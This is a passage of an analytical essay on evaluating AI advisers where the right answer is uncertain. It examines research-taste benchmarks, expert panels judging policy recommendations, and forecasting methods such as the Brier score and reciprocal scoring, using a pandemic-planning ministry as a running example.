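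Conversation is much less reliable for the 23% of disagreements that come from different expectations. If one researcher persuades another that a technique will generalise, they agree, but neither knows whether it will. The 21% that come from different weights may not involve a mistake. In one conversation, a researcher favoured a proposal for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) because it was a simple first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another. They agreed to differ, although she became less confident that hers was better and scored the two equally.

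Comparing each researcher with the other pair is a good safeguard against simple deference. If partners only deferred to each other, the two pairs would drift towards different compromises, so there would be no reason to expect more agreement between them. But the comparison can't rule out the influence of opinions that all four researchers already held. If most people at MATS and Constellation think a line of research is no longer productive, both pairs may reach that view separately. Discussion probably removed some real mistakes from the ratings, but the rise in agreement doesn't show whether it also strengthened a shared prejudice.

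### What the filter leaves out

Baig and colleagues built the final test from pairs of proposals that a single researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about after discussion. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. They also allowed pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which gave them many more pairs. Requiring the two-point gap raised agreement from 68% to 83% for proposals that answered the same question, and from 64% to 79% for those that answered different ones.

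This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances, which reduced the test to 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the answers 77% of the time. For most pairs, the two proposals answered different questions, and often no single researcher outside the original discussions had scored both. The estimate therefore compares the scores that the two proposals received from the researchers in the other pair, who may be different people for each proposal. Baig and colleagues also report the more usual measure, which uses only pairs where one other researcher scored both proposals. It gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. The 77% estimate could have been anywhere from 70% to 82% if a different random selection of pairs had been dropped to meet the ten-appearance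 limit.

Each of the ten researchers scored about 54 proposals, enough to form roughly 1,400 pairs each, or about 14,000 in total. All the figures above come from the roughly 1% of pairs that met the confidence and score-gap rules. When researchers were less than strongly confident, agreement stayed close to 50% whatever the score gap. A research director choosing among three plausible answers to the same question would usually face this kind of lower-confidence choice, which the 77% figure does not cover.

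The filter never checks whether the other researchers agree, so it isn't circular. Most of those researchers disagreed with the official answer on 16 of the 92 pairs, and they split evenly on another six. But Baig and colleagues justified the rules by showing that the rules raised agreement in the same data, so agreement might well be lower on new proposals. They also collected ratings for 24 more questions from four of the ten researchers, using a slightly different method. Agreement was much lower, so they considered the data worse and left it out.

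Baig and colleagues argue that human judgment has to serve as the truth on the tasks that are hardest to verify, and that because people often disagree, the test should concentrate on cases where they agree. This makes sense as a way to find weak models. A reference answer that amounts to a coin toss adds only noise to the score, and a model that misses differences obvious to researchers is unlikely to be much use on subtle ones. A high score would be harder to interpret, since a model could learn to recognise obviously weak proposals and still be useless for choosing between two good ones.

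Strong confidence and a large score gap select for reliability, meaning answers that other researchers tend to share. They may not select for correctness, since Kahneman and Klein found confidence to be a poor guide to skill. The 92 answers also come from only six of the ten researchers, one of whom supplied 38 and another 27.

The 77% agreement can give a rough estimate of the researchers' accuracy. Suppose that one proposal in every pair is better, that all the researchers are equally accurate, and that their errors are independent. Two researchers with accuracy *r* would then agree on r² + (1 − r)² of the pairs. Agreement of 77% gives *r* ≈ 0.87, so a model that always picked the better proposal would score 87%. The 53% agreement before discussion and filtering gives *r* ≈ 0.62. If the researchers shared some errors, their true accuracies would be lower.

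### When the raters are mostly noise

Low agreement also makes it hard to compare authors. Baig and colleagues asked researchers to compare paraphrased human proposals with AI-written ones, this time without a discussion or confidence ratings. The AI-written proposals won about half the time. This is weak evidence that the AI system writes proposals as good as people's, because the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time. With ratings that noisy, even a much better set of proposals could win close to half its comparisons. In another comparison, proposals from the elaborate selection process also won only about half the time against proposals from the same model without it. Baig and colleagues attributed both results mostly to noise.

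In an earlier, more realistic test in December 2025, they entered two AI-written proposals, picked from 40, in the first round of selection for the fellowship without telling the people choosing. One came 37th out of 74 and the other last. Nobody noticed that an AI system had written them. Two proposals are far too few to compare AI systems with researchers, but the result shows that people can mistake an AI-written proposal for a colleague's work and still think it is bad.

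### Nineteen models and 92 pairs

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the final 92 pairs. Scores ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Claude Fable 5, with Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Some strong models did poorly, including Claude Opus 5 at 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 48%.

With 92 independent pairs, the standard error of a score near 50% is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052

or about five percentage points. A model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, which is almost exactly the range that the 19 models covered. Fable 5's 60% means about 55 correct answers out of 92. A single guesser would do that well about 4% of the time, but the best of 19 independent guessers would do so about half the time.

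The real uncertainty is larger because the pairs overlap. Four proposals each appear in ten pairs, which together make up 40 of the 92, so a model that misjudges one of these proposals can get ten pairs wrong. If the 92 pairs were only as informative as 50 independent ones, the standard error would be seven percentage points, and random guessing would usually score between 36% and 64%.

The gap between Fable 5's 60% and the researchers' 77% looks fairly solid if the pairs are independent. But when Baig and colleagues removed the four most common proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% on the remaining 52 pairs and the researchers' estimated agreement fell to about 70%, leaving a gap of eight points with a standard error of about nine. The researchers, unlike the models, had also discussed the proposals in pairs before settling on their scores.

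There is some evidence that Fable 5 performs better than chance. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time. It was the only model to improve in both versions, but both use the same 92 pairs, so the two results aren't independent.

Seven of the 19 models scored below 50%, but a model guessing at random would do so about half the time, so only a very low score is informative. A score well below 40% would probably mean that the model preferred the proposals the researchers rejected, but the score alone couldn't show whether the model or the researchers had better judgment.

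### Order, questions and novelty

Baig and colleagues also looked for reasons why the models matched the researchers so rarely, and one was sensitivity to the order of the proposals. Each model gave a probability that the first proposal was the researcher's favourite, and swapping the two changed this probability by an average of 25 percentage points for the most sensitive model but only four for Fable 5. The final scores average the two orders, but models that were more sensitive to order still tended to score lower, presumably because they could not judge the proposals' quality reliably.

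Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, which the rubric excluded for both people and models. When two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on this criterion, compared with 5% when the questions were different. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models by an average of 17 percentage points on the same-question pairs. There are only 18 such pairs, so the gain is about three more correct answers per model.

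Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, more important and more tractable. The models' novelty ratings correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with the models' own. Their importance ratings correlated strongly with their own preferences (0.56 to 0.83) and only weakly with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). The models could therefore identify a quality that correlated with the researchers' approval but didn't use it when choosing, so a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge.

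These correlations also show that researchers tended to favour novel proposals, which is evidence against the idea that expert ratings always reward convention. However, this preference was observed only among proposals already selected for their resemblance to existing work, so it may not extend to very unusual ones.

Scores also depended on the instructions. Under the standard instructions, a model must predict how one particular researcher scored the proposals and set aside its own taste. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own judgment, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while Grok 4.5 fell from 58% to 50%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, also reached 62%, ahead of Fable 5. It did noticeably worse without the four most common proposals, so its high score was probably due largely to luck on those.

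Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' earlier ratings, which helped some models but not others. The models' explanations often used crude rules about a person's habits. One described a researcher as a conservative scorer who marked down projects that relied heavily on synthetic data. A model that learns such habits could raise its agreement score without getting better at judging research.

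### Rating arguments when nobody can check the conclusion

*TASTE* deals with disagreement by discarding most of the pairs. Cooper and colleagues, who created the Conceptual Reasoning Index, keep the disagreement and allow for it when interpreting scores. Their argument dataset, LMCA, contains 560 positions, 1,461 arguments about them and 2,140 ratings. A companion test, ACCoRD, checks whether a model's judgments are consistent.

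On LMCA, a model rates the arguments, and its score depends on how well its ratings correlate with the human ones. The score includes arguments of middling quality as well as very good and very bad ones, so it covers more of the difficult cases than *TASTE* does. Including them also leaves random error in the ratings, which produces the ceiling of about 85 out of 100. The 77% on *TASTE* is how often other researchers match the answers, so a model could in principle exceed it.

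LMCA depends heavily on one main rater. If each of its 1,461 arguments has at least one rating, only 679 of the 2,140 ratings are second or later ratings, so at least 782 arguments have just one. A single careful rater can apply the same standard throughout, which may make the data more consistent than a panel's. But a model that scored close to 85 might mostly have learned to predict how one person rates arguments, including that person's blind spots.

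LMCA rests on the plausible idea that people can judge an argument even when they can't verify its conclusion. For example, one argument that governments should give less weight to benefits in the distant future is that most people would rather have £100 today than next year. This argument is weak whether or not its conclusion is right, because people's impatience about their own money doesn't show that benefits to someone else matter less. A rater can explain this flaw to someone who missed it, and that person can check the explanation without deciding whether the conclusion is right. Two experts who disagree about the conclusion could easily agree that this argument fails.

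The same approach would help with the ministry's stockpiling memo. Suppose the memo relies on families to care for patients at home but doesn't cover what happens when the carers fall ill. An expert who favours the mixed plan could still mark the memo down for this omission, and others could see that the objection is fair without waiting for a pandemic.

But many arguments have no clear flaw, and raters must then decide how much they matter. Another argument for giving less weight to distant benefits is that economic growth will probably make future people richer, so an extra pound will do less for them. This reasoning has no clear flaw, but to judge its strength, a rater has to estimate how likely growth is to continue for centuries. That is the same sort of factual expectation that caused 23% of the disagreements in *TASTE*. Ratings of such arguments therefore depend partly on beliefs that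 nobody can check, much as ratings of conclusions do.

A rater may also be more forgiving of an argument whose conclusion they like. Researchers could test for this by comparing the marks that raters who accept a position and raters who reject it give to the same arguments for it. The dataset has one main rater, so it doesn't allow much of this comparison.

A recommendation can also be poor even if each of its arguments is rated highly. The ministry's memo could contain ten respectable arguments and leave out the decisive one, and a panel that hadn't thought of that argument would not notice. Argument ratings are therefore probably better for catching bad reasoning than for identifying the best plan.

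### Judgments that researchers make in their ordinary work

Recruiting researchers to rate proposals is slow and expensive, but some of their judgments already exist. SoundnessBench takes its answers from conference reviewers, who score papers for soundness, roughly whether the methods and evidence support the claims. Soundness is a narrower question than which of two proposals is better, and reviewers can judge it partly by checking for specific faults, such as a missing comparison. But reviewers usually read a finished paper, so their scores may reflect the results of the experiments as well as the quality of the plan. Anyone using these scores to judge advice given before the work began has to separate the two.

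Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had models read scientific literature up to a cutoff in 2025 and write research proposals, then scored the proposals by how closely they matched what the same research communities published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the six models were good at predicting broad directions and much worse at predicting concrete approaches. Months of work on a project are stronger evidence that researchers value it than a score they gave in ten minutes. But the method rewards models for predicting where a field will go, whether or not it should go there, so a brilliant proposal that nobody pursued would score badly.

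Experimental results can replace opinion in judging some parts of research. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems with measurable results. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the findings, while the same separate coding agent did the programming for every model. Sherburn measured how much computing a model needed to match the best human expert's result on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Because Sherburn chose the problems in advance, the test leaves out the decision about what to study, which is a large part of what the researchers in *TASTE* were judging.

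## Policy recommendations judged by experts

Sherburn could compare models' research choices with experts' by running the experiments. A ministry can't test two plans on the same pandemic. Even if it could, someone would still have to decide how much disruption is acceptable to save a life, and judge whether the health service could carry out each plan, before choosing one.

### Effects, values and feasibility

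An adviser that recommends the mixed plan is predicting its effects, such as how many people would die and how long schools would stay closed. It is also weighing those effects against each other and against the plan's cost, which requires value judgments. And it is assuming that the ministry has the staff and legal powers to carry out the plan, and that the public would tolerate it for as long as it lasts.

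Experts can agree about a policy's effects but disagree about whether the benefits are worth the harms, or whether the policy is feasible. Suppose two epidemiologists both expect the mixed plan to save 2,000 more lives in a severe pandemic than the large stockpile would, and to keep schools closed eight weeks longer. The first thinks the lives are worth the lost schooling and picks the mixed plan, while the second disagrees and picks the stockpile. A third shares the first one's predictions and priorities but picks the stockpile because they think the country has too few community nurses to treat patients at home. The second and third experts' preference labels are identical, even though hiring more nurses would change only the third's mind.

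An overall label can even hide the panel's support for every step of an argument. Here is an invented panel of nine:

| Experts | Would the mixed plan save more lives? | Would the extra lives justify the disruption? | Could the ministry carry it out? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three** | No | Yes | Yes | Large stockpile |
| **Three** | Yes | No | Yes | Large stockpile |
| **Three** | Yes | Yes | No | Large stockpile |
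| **All nine** | 6 say yes | 6 say yes | 6 say yes | 9 choose the large stockpile |

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. An adviser that recommended the mixed plan would agree with none of the nine experts, although each of the plan's premises has the support of two-thirds of them. Each group also rejects the plan for a different reason, so the unanimous vote makes the consensus look stronger than it is.

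The parts also need different raters. Predictions about effects can be right or wrong, so epidemiologists are the natural people to ask, even though they rarely get feedback on such predictions. They have no special authority on how to weigh schooling against deaths. Feasibility is mostly factual, but hospital managers and budget officials probably know more about it than epidemiologists do.

Some evaluations already rate different aspects of a policy separately. In *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), AI models simulated Canadian adults with different skills, and each simulated adult rated its support for each policy, the policy's effectiveness and the likely personal benefit. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) compares policies addressing AI harms by how much harm they would prevent, what experts think they would cost, and how acceptable they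 would be to the public and politicians.

Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, recruited five people with experience of government policymaking to rate recommendations by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whereas Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025), in *Sci2Pol*, used a model judge to grade policy briefs. GPT-4o based its recommendations on findings from British and American reviews of care homes, foster care and child protection. Without an example to follow, it averaged between 2.89 and 2.97 out of 3 for coherence, depending on the set of reviews, and between 2.79 and 2.86 for relevance to the evidence. But the experts thought only about 60% of the recommendations were practical enough to act on, which the coherence and relevance scores don't show.

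The model scored lower, between 2.46 and 2.55, for similarity to the human reviewers' recommendations. Edwards and colleagues suggest that the model offers a different perspective. It may also have missed things that the reviewers knew from investigating the cases. The ratings can't settle this, because the experts didn't agree much with one another and none of the criteria measured whether a recommendation would work.

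### Ten papers on Chinese social security

Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, asked experts for an overall ranking and their reasons. They started with the 61 papers that the journal *Chinese Social Security Review* published in 2024, left out purely theoretical papers and those with thin recommendations, and drew ten from the remaining 28, keeping the topics varied. The topics included pensions, care for disabled elderly people and insurance for delivery riders.

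For each paper, the researchers removed the recommendations and gave the rest to two models, GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, with web search switched off. Three experts read the same shortened paper and three sets of recommendations in random order, one from each model and one from the original paper. They ranked the sets, with ties allowed, and commented on each.

The models wrote in bullet points and the researchers in paragraphs, which would have revealed who wrote what. Ke and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 condense the researchers' text into bullet points, and a separate group of experts checked that the meaning was preserved. This kept the ranking blind, but DeepSeek-R1 was itself one of the models being ranked against the researchers. Any supporting argument it left out would have counted against the researchers.

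DeepSeek-R1 came first on nine of the ten papers. The researchers came first on one and second on eight, and GPT-4o came last on nine. If the experts had no preference between DeepSeek-R1 and the researchers, DeepSeek-R1 would beat them on nine or more papers only about 1% of the time. The lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which papers were sampled, but it could reflect the tastes of these three experts, who ranked all ten papers. The published ranks combine their votes, so they don't show how often the three agreed.

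The experts ranked DeepSeek-R1's recommendations first, but their comments were more mixed. They thought its proposals were more novel and specific than the researchers', and better at coordinating several departments and setting numerical targets. They also thought its proposals were less practical, slower to produce results, worse at controlling costs and risks, and likely to meet more resistance. They found GPT-4o's proposals vague and weak, though slightly quicker to take effect. A finance ministry could accept all of these comments and still reasonably prefer the researchers' proposals.

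One of DeepSeek-R1's proposals for delivery riders also shows how a value judgment can be mistaken for a technical detail. It would link workers' social security contributions to priority for school places and public housing. This might well persuade more riders to contribute, but it would put children at a disadvantage if their parents couldn't afford to. Ke and colleagues present the idea as an innovative incentive. They summarised the experts' comments with 16 common labels, and the closest to fairness is whether a policy covers many groups.

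Ke and colleagues think DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4o partly because its training suited it to Chinese conditions. But DeepSeek-R1 also reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4o doesn't, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Both models are well behind current ones.

Another weakness of overall preferences is that they don't record how much better the winner was, so a model with only slightly higher ratings can be preferred much more often. In *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?* (2026), a newer study of Chinese pensions, 27 people with backgrounds such as economics and insurance rated three models' reasoning on 12 cases without knowing which model was which. A specialised model averaged 3.54 out of 5 for soundness, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the general model used as its teacher, averaged 3.47. Yet the raters chose the specialised model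 as the most trustworthy 48% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 36%.

### Public comments on American rules

Before a US federal agency finalises a new rule, it usually publishes a proposal and invites anyone to comment. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments and built a test from 558 sets of proposed rules. They asked models for feedback on the proposals and compared it with comments from companies, labor unions, campaign groups, officials and members of the public. About 30% of comments show specialised knowledge, though the commenters aren't a panel of neutral experts.

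For each point that a model made, a search program looked for the most similar points in the real comments. A model judge then decided whether each pair took the same position, took opposing positions or made different points. The agreement score is

agreement = same / (same + opposing)

The models scored between 0.43 and 0.66 overall, while real commenters scored 0.75 when compared with one another. Most models scored lowest with labor unions. GPT-5 scored 0.61 with unions and 0.68 with industry, and Llama 3.3 scored 0.26 with unions and 0.44 with industry.

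These scores cover only 21% to 33% of the points the models made. Another 55% to 63% were on the same topic as a real comment but made a point that no commenter had made, and the rest had no counterpart. The points in these two groups could be irrelevant or could be useful ones that every commenter missed, and the agreement score can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Spangher and colleagues give two main explanations for the models' low scores. One is hedging, where the same model agrees with a real point in one place and disagrees with it in another. This happened with 18% of the real points that could be scored, and with 33% of those made by unions. Hedging explains only part of the gap, because overall agreement rose only from 0.53 to 0.59 when they counted each real point once.

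The other explanation is that models tend to produce the same kinds of arguments as government and industry commenters. About 60% of GPT-5 mini's points were procedural, compared with 16% of people's. Models also agreed more often with procedural and economic arguments than with arguments about safety, health or the environment. Three-quarters of the unions' points were about safety, compared with 6% of the models'. Adjusting for this difference roughly halved the gap between unions and other groups.

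Telling a model to write as a union changed the side it took much more than the arguments it made. Spangher and colleagues infer that the models lack information about what each group wants. When the researchers gave GPT-5 facts from comments on other rules, the share of its points that matched a real comment rose from 18% to 25%.

Both the models and other commenters agree with unions less than with any other group, so the models' low agreement does not by itself show bias against unions. Spangher and colleagues write in their main text that models agree with unions even less than other commenters do, but in an appendix they conclude from the limited comparisons available that the models are no more opposed to unions than other commenters are. Their comparison within the same set of rules includes only six pairs involving unions, and they say the proper test remains to be done.

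The exact scores also depend on the model judge. When four other model judges rated a sample of pairs, they confirmed only 18% to 33% of the pairs the original judge had labeled opposing. Two of the four also found that agreement was lowest with unions, but they ranked the models differently.

Even a reliable score of this kind wouldn't show whose position was right. If a union demands an expensive safety measure and an employers' group opposes it, no adviser can agree with both. The agencies fully accepted only 25% of the comments they answered and rejected 35%. Spangher and colleagues present the test as a measure of whether models can represent what different groups think, and they don't claim that the comments are correct.

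### Who should get housing first

Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Would an LLM Do?*, compared models with experts on policies to reduce homelessness. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, tested the more immediate decision of who should get scarce housing first. They used assessments of 1,584 households in St. Louis from 2021 to 2024. A model read two households' answers to a questionnaire and chose which household should get the more intensive help. The researchers then combined many thousands of these choices into a ranking. To keep the records confidential, they ran the models on their own computers. This limited them to two small models, a Llama and a DeepSeek, which were much weaker than the leading models of the time.

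The models' rankings were barely correlated with the two official vulnerability scores used in St. Louis (between −0.20 and 0.22). They were also poor predictors of which households received intensive help. Pokharel and colleagues measured this by the chance that a ranking places a household that got intensive help above one that didn't, so a random ranking would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.51 and 0.62. The official scores did only slightly better, between 0.51 and 0.69, and the 0.69 was for single adults. Neither the models nor the official scores predicted well for families or young people.

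The models' inconsistency is good evidence against them that doesn't depend on any expert standard. When Pokharel and colleagues ran each model twice on the same households, the two rankings correlated at only 0.03 to 0.48. A ranking's expected correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability. For a reliability of 0.03 that limit is about 0.17, so those rankings could hardly have matched the official scores. For 0.48, which the DeepSeek model reached for single adults, the limit is about 0.69. Its correlations with the official scores were only 0.07 to 0.16, so random variation explains little of the disagreement in that case.

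That remaining disagreement doesn't prove that the model's ranking was worse. Critics say the more widely used official score is biased against some groups and oversimplifies people's needs. The caseworkers' decisions depended partly on what housing was available, and earlier research found that caseworkers sometimes favoured less vulnerable households that would benefit more from intensive help. Even a model that matched the caseworkers' decisions perfectly wouldn't necessarily have ranked households well, because it would also have reproduced the effects of housing shortages.

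Values are another source of disagreement. In an earlier experiment, 458 online workers chose which of two households should get long-term housing. Some favoured the household more likely to become homeless again, and others the one less likely to. When Pokharel and colleagues gave a different set of models only these risk predictions, GPT-3.5 nearly always favoured the household at higher risk, while the others favoured the one at lower risk. A model could predict the risks perfectly and still disagree with a panel that had different priorities.

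A low score is therefore a reason to find out where the adviser and the panel disagree. If the pandemic panel rejects the mixed plan because it expects a shortage of nurses, the ministry can check how many nurses are available. If the panel accepts every prediction in the memo but cares more about schooling than the adviser does, more research on antivirals won't resolve the disagreement.

### One standard or several

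Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge the flaws in the official scores but still give them some weight, because the scores came from a political process that reflects society's decision about who should get help. This is probably the best argument for using a single standard even where values are involved. If each caseworker or AI system applied its own definition of need, two households in the same position could get different treatment. The case for one standard is simpler for predictions, such as whether the mixed plan would save more lives, because they have a correct answer and pooling experts' estimates removes some of their random error.

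Having several standards also makes it easier to find one that makes the adviser look good. An adviser that answers ten two-option questions by tossing a coin has about a 5% chance of matching a given panel on at least eight. With seven panels whose answers are unrelated, the chance of matching at least one of them that well rises to about 33%, and the developer could then report only that panel. Overlap between real panels' answers would lower this chance, but evaluators should still name the panel before they see any scores.

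The best argument for using several standards is that different groups notice different things. In Spangher and colleagues' data, 63% of industry's concerns were mainly economic and 67% of law firms' were mainly legal, while individuals wrote most about the environment and public health. No group raised the full range of concerns. Averaging can also hide a conflict that a minister needs to know about. If five experts give the mixed plan 9 out of 10 and the other four give it 2 because of the burden on families caring for patients at home, the average is 5.9, although no expert gave a score close to that. A minister who saw both sets of scores might keep the plan and pay for more help for carers.

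Each approach seems right for a different part of the recommendation. Evaluators can pool estimates of the predicted effects from people with relevant knowledge. They can report each group's ratings on values separately, unless a legitimate public body has already decided how to weigh the competing interests. They should ask the people who would carry out the plan whether it is feasible. The ministry still needs to make a single decision, but it can state how much weight it gave each part.

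### Who chooses the panel

Whoever chooses the raters has a lot of influence over the score. Edwards and colleagues interviewed candidates and chose people with experience of government policymaking. Such people should be good at judging whether an agency could adopt a recommendation, but they may be too quick to dismiss one that officials find awkward. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, the researchers themselves served as the expert panel, and they say that policymakers and regulators should fill that role in practice. An adviser's developer has an interest in the result, so somebody else should choose the panel.

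Choosing a panel at random from a profession would prevent favouritism but reproduce the profession's leanings. If 70% of epidemiologists prefer large stockpiles, a majority of a random panel of nine will share that preference about 90% of the time. An adviser that shares the preference will score well, whether the preference comes from evidence or habit.

A shared leaning can be justified. Nearly all epidemiologists favour measles vaccination because the evidence for it is very strong, and an evenly split panel would be less accurate. But a profession can also lean one way because of who joins it, who employs its members or, as with Britain's pandemic advisers before 2020, how free they are to disagree.

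Evaluators can look for signs of this by asking experts for their predictions and preferences separately. If the experts who most dislike school closures also expect closures to save the fewest lives, their values may be affecting their predictions. Their predictions could also be affecting their preferences, since someone who expects closures to achieve little has good reason to dislike them. Comparing ministry staff with university researchers, or British experts with Japanese ones, would help show whether a view depends on a particular employer or government. Hospital nurses and economists could question assumptions that epidemiologists learned in training.

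Political balance on a panel is more useful for judging values than for judging facts. A panel that mirrors the electorate has a good claim to decide how much schooling the country should give up to prevent a death, but its balance doesn't help it estimate how fast a virus will spread. If a ministry asks epidemiologists only which plan is better, their answers will reflect their views on schooling as well as their expertise, and nobody reading the score will be able to tell how much those views affected it.

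## Forecasts scored by closeness to other forecasters

Whether the mixed plan would save more lives than the large stockpile is a factual question, so evaluators could in principle grade the adviser's prediction against what happens. Forecasters have a standard way to do this once a question resolves, meaning its answer becomes known. But many of a ministry's most important questions never resolve, so some researchers score forecasters on those questions by how well they predict one another's forecasts.

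### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability that a forecaster gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the adviser makes three forecasts about next winter:

| Event | Forecast | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More flu admissions than last year** | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
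| **A shortage of flu vaccine** | 70% | No | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| **Schools close in any region** | 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The adviser's average Brier score is 0.18. A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25, which *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) uses as a reference point. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) converts the Brier score to a Brier Index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100, on which constant 50% forecasts score 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The adviser's index would be about 58.

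The Brier score rewards honesty. If the adviser believes that an event is 70% likely but reports a probability *q*, its expected score is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q²

which is lowest when *q* is 0.7. An honest report has an expected score of 0.21, and an exaggerated report of 90% has one of 0.25. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

### Questions that never resolve

Evaluators have no result against which to score a forecast about 2100 or a counterfactual forecast, such as one about the effects of a plan the ministry rejected. They can score a conditional forecast, such as how many people will die if the government requires masks, only if the government then requires them.

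Even an accurate pair of conditional forecasts may not show what a policy does. Suppose a severe wave and a mild one are equally likely, and a mask mandate would cut deaths by 10% in either. The government would impose one in 80% of severe waves but only 20% of mild ones:

| | Deaths without a mandate | Deaths with a mandate | Chance of a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severe wave** | 400,000 | 360,000 | 80% |
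| **Mild wave** | 200,000 | 180,000 | 20% |

A perfect forecaster would expect 324,000 deaths if there is a mandate and 240,000 if there isn't, because a mandate is a sign of a severe wave. A minister who subtracted the two would wrongly conclude that the mandate would cause 84,000 deaths. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a bad economy helps the opposition win an election and then continues after it.

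In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem by instead asking forecasters how many people will die as things stand, and how many would die if the government imposed the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. The difference is the policy's predicted effect. But nobody will ever observe the second number, so the forecasters need some other reason to work hard and report honestly.

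### Predicting another team's median

Reciprocal scoring offers forecasters a prize for predicting the forecasts of other skilled forecasters. Karger and colleagues recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two teams that do not communicate. Each person's prize depends on the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median.

The idea is that a forecaster who expects the other team to research the question carefully can best predict that team's answer by doing the same. *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

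Forecasters rewarded for matching each other can also settle on an inaccurate answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all do no work and say zero, do a quick search and say 100 million, or build a serious model and say 500 million. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. To rule out the low-effort answers, Karger and colleagues assume that everyone knows at least one forecaster always works hard, that the prize is worth the effort, and that the forecasters expect hard work to lead them all to the same answer.

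Their more general model has forecasters who care about the truth as well as the prize. Such a forecaster does best by reporting

f = (α E[θ] + π E[f̄]) / (α + π)

where θ is the true answer, f̄ is the other forecasters' average, E[ ] is what this forecaster expects each to be, α is how much they care about the truth, and π is the size of the prize. In the model, each forecaster's research gives the true answer plus an independent random error. Their own finding is therefore their best guess of both the truth and the average, and they report it honestly.

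If the errors are shared instead of independent, the teams can agree closely on a wrong answer without losing any money. The model also leaves out any estimate that everyone already knows, and adding one changes the result. Suppose a well-known epidemiological model predicts 300,000 deaths and a forecaster's own research, which is equally reliable, points to 400,000. Their honest estimate is 350,000. But they know the other forecasters have also seen the 300,000, and they can't be sure what the others found privately. If all the forecasters care equally about the truth and the prize, this one does best by reporting about 333,000. If they care only about the prize, they all report 300,000 and ignore their own research.

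Karger and colleagues also discuss the worry that a forecaster may ignore valuable information because the other team probably lacks it. They suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But a larger team doesn't help much with an insight that none of its members could reach.

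### Testing the method on questions with answers

Karger and colleagues first tested reciprocal scoring on questions that would soon resolve. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. The researchers offered one group prizes for accuracy and another prizes for closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. They told a control group that its prizes would be drawn at random.

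Errors were measured relative to the control group's, so more negative numbers mean greater accuracy. The median was −0.53 for people rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for people rewarded for closeness to the panel, and −0.34 for the control group. The 17 superforecasters on the panel were much more accurate, at −0.87. On a second measure, which also used each person's estimates of the range of likely values, people rewarded for accuracy did significantly better than people rewarded for closeness (−0.61 against −0.51).

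This is good evidence that people will work about as hard to predict a skilled panel as to predict events. It is weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring, because the panel's prizes depended on what actually happened. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of such methods, notes that the experiment was closer to scoring people against a proxy for the truth than to having two groups predict each other. When two teams predict only each other, only their members' habits and wish to be right tie their forecasts to the outcome.

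### Thirteen pandemic policies

The second test resembled the ministry's problem. In summer 2020, Karger and colleagues gave two teams of about a dozen top forecasters two weeks to predict American COVID-19 deaths as things stood and under each of 13 policies. Eleven were single measures, such as closing schools or requiring masks, and two were bundles. The researchers paid the forecasters by reciprocal scoring.

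The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. The teams' combined forecasts ranked a bundle of masks and a three-week stay-at-home order first, with a forecast of more than 40,000 lives saved that year, and a $20 billion vaccine prize last. Karger and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the method gives stable answers. The agreement does show that the rankings were reliable, but the teams had access to the same epidemiological models and news, and each was paid to match the other.

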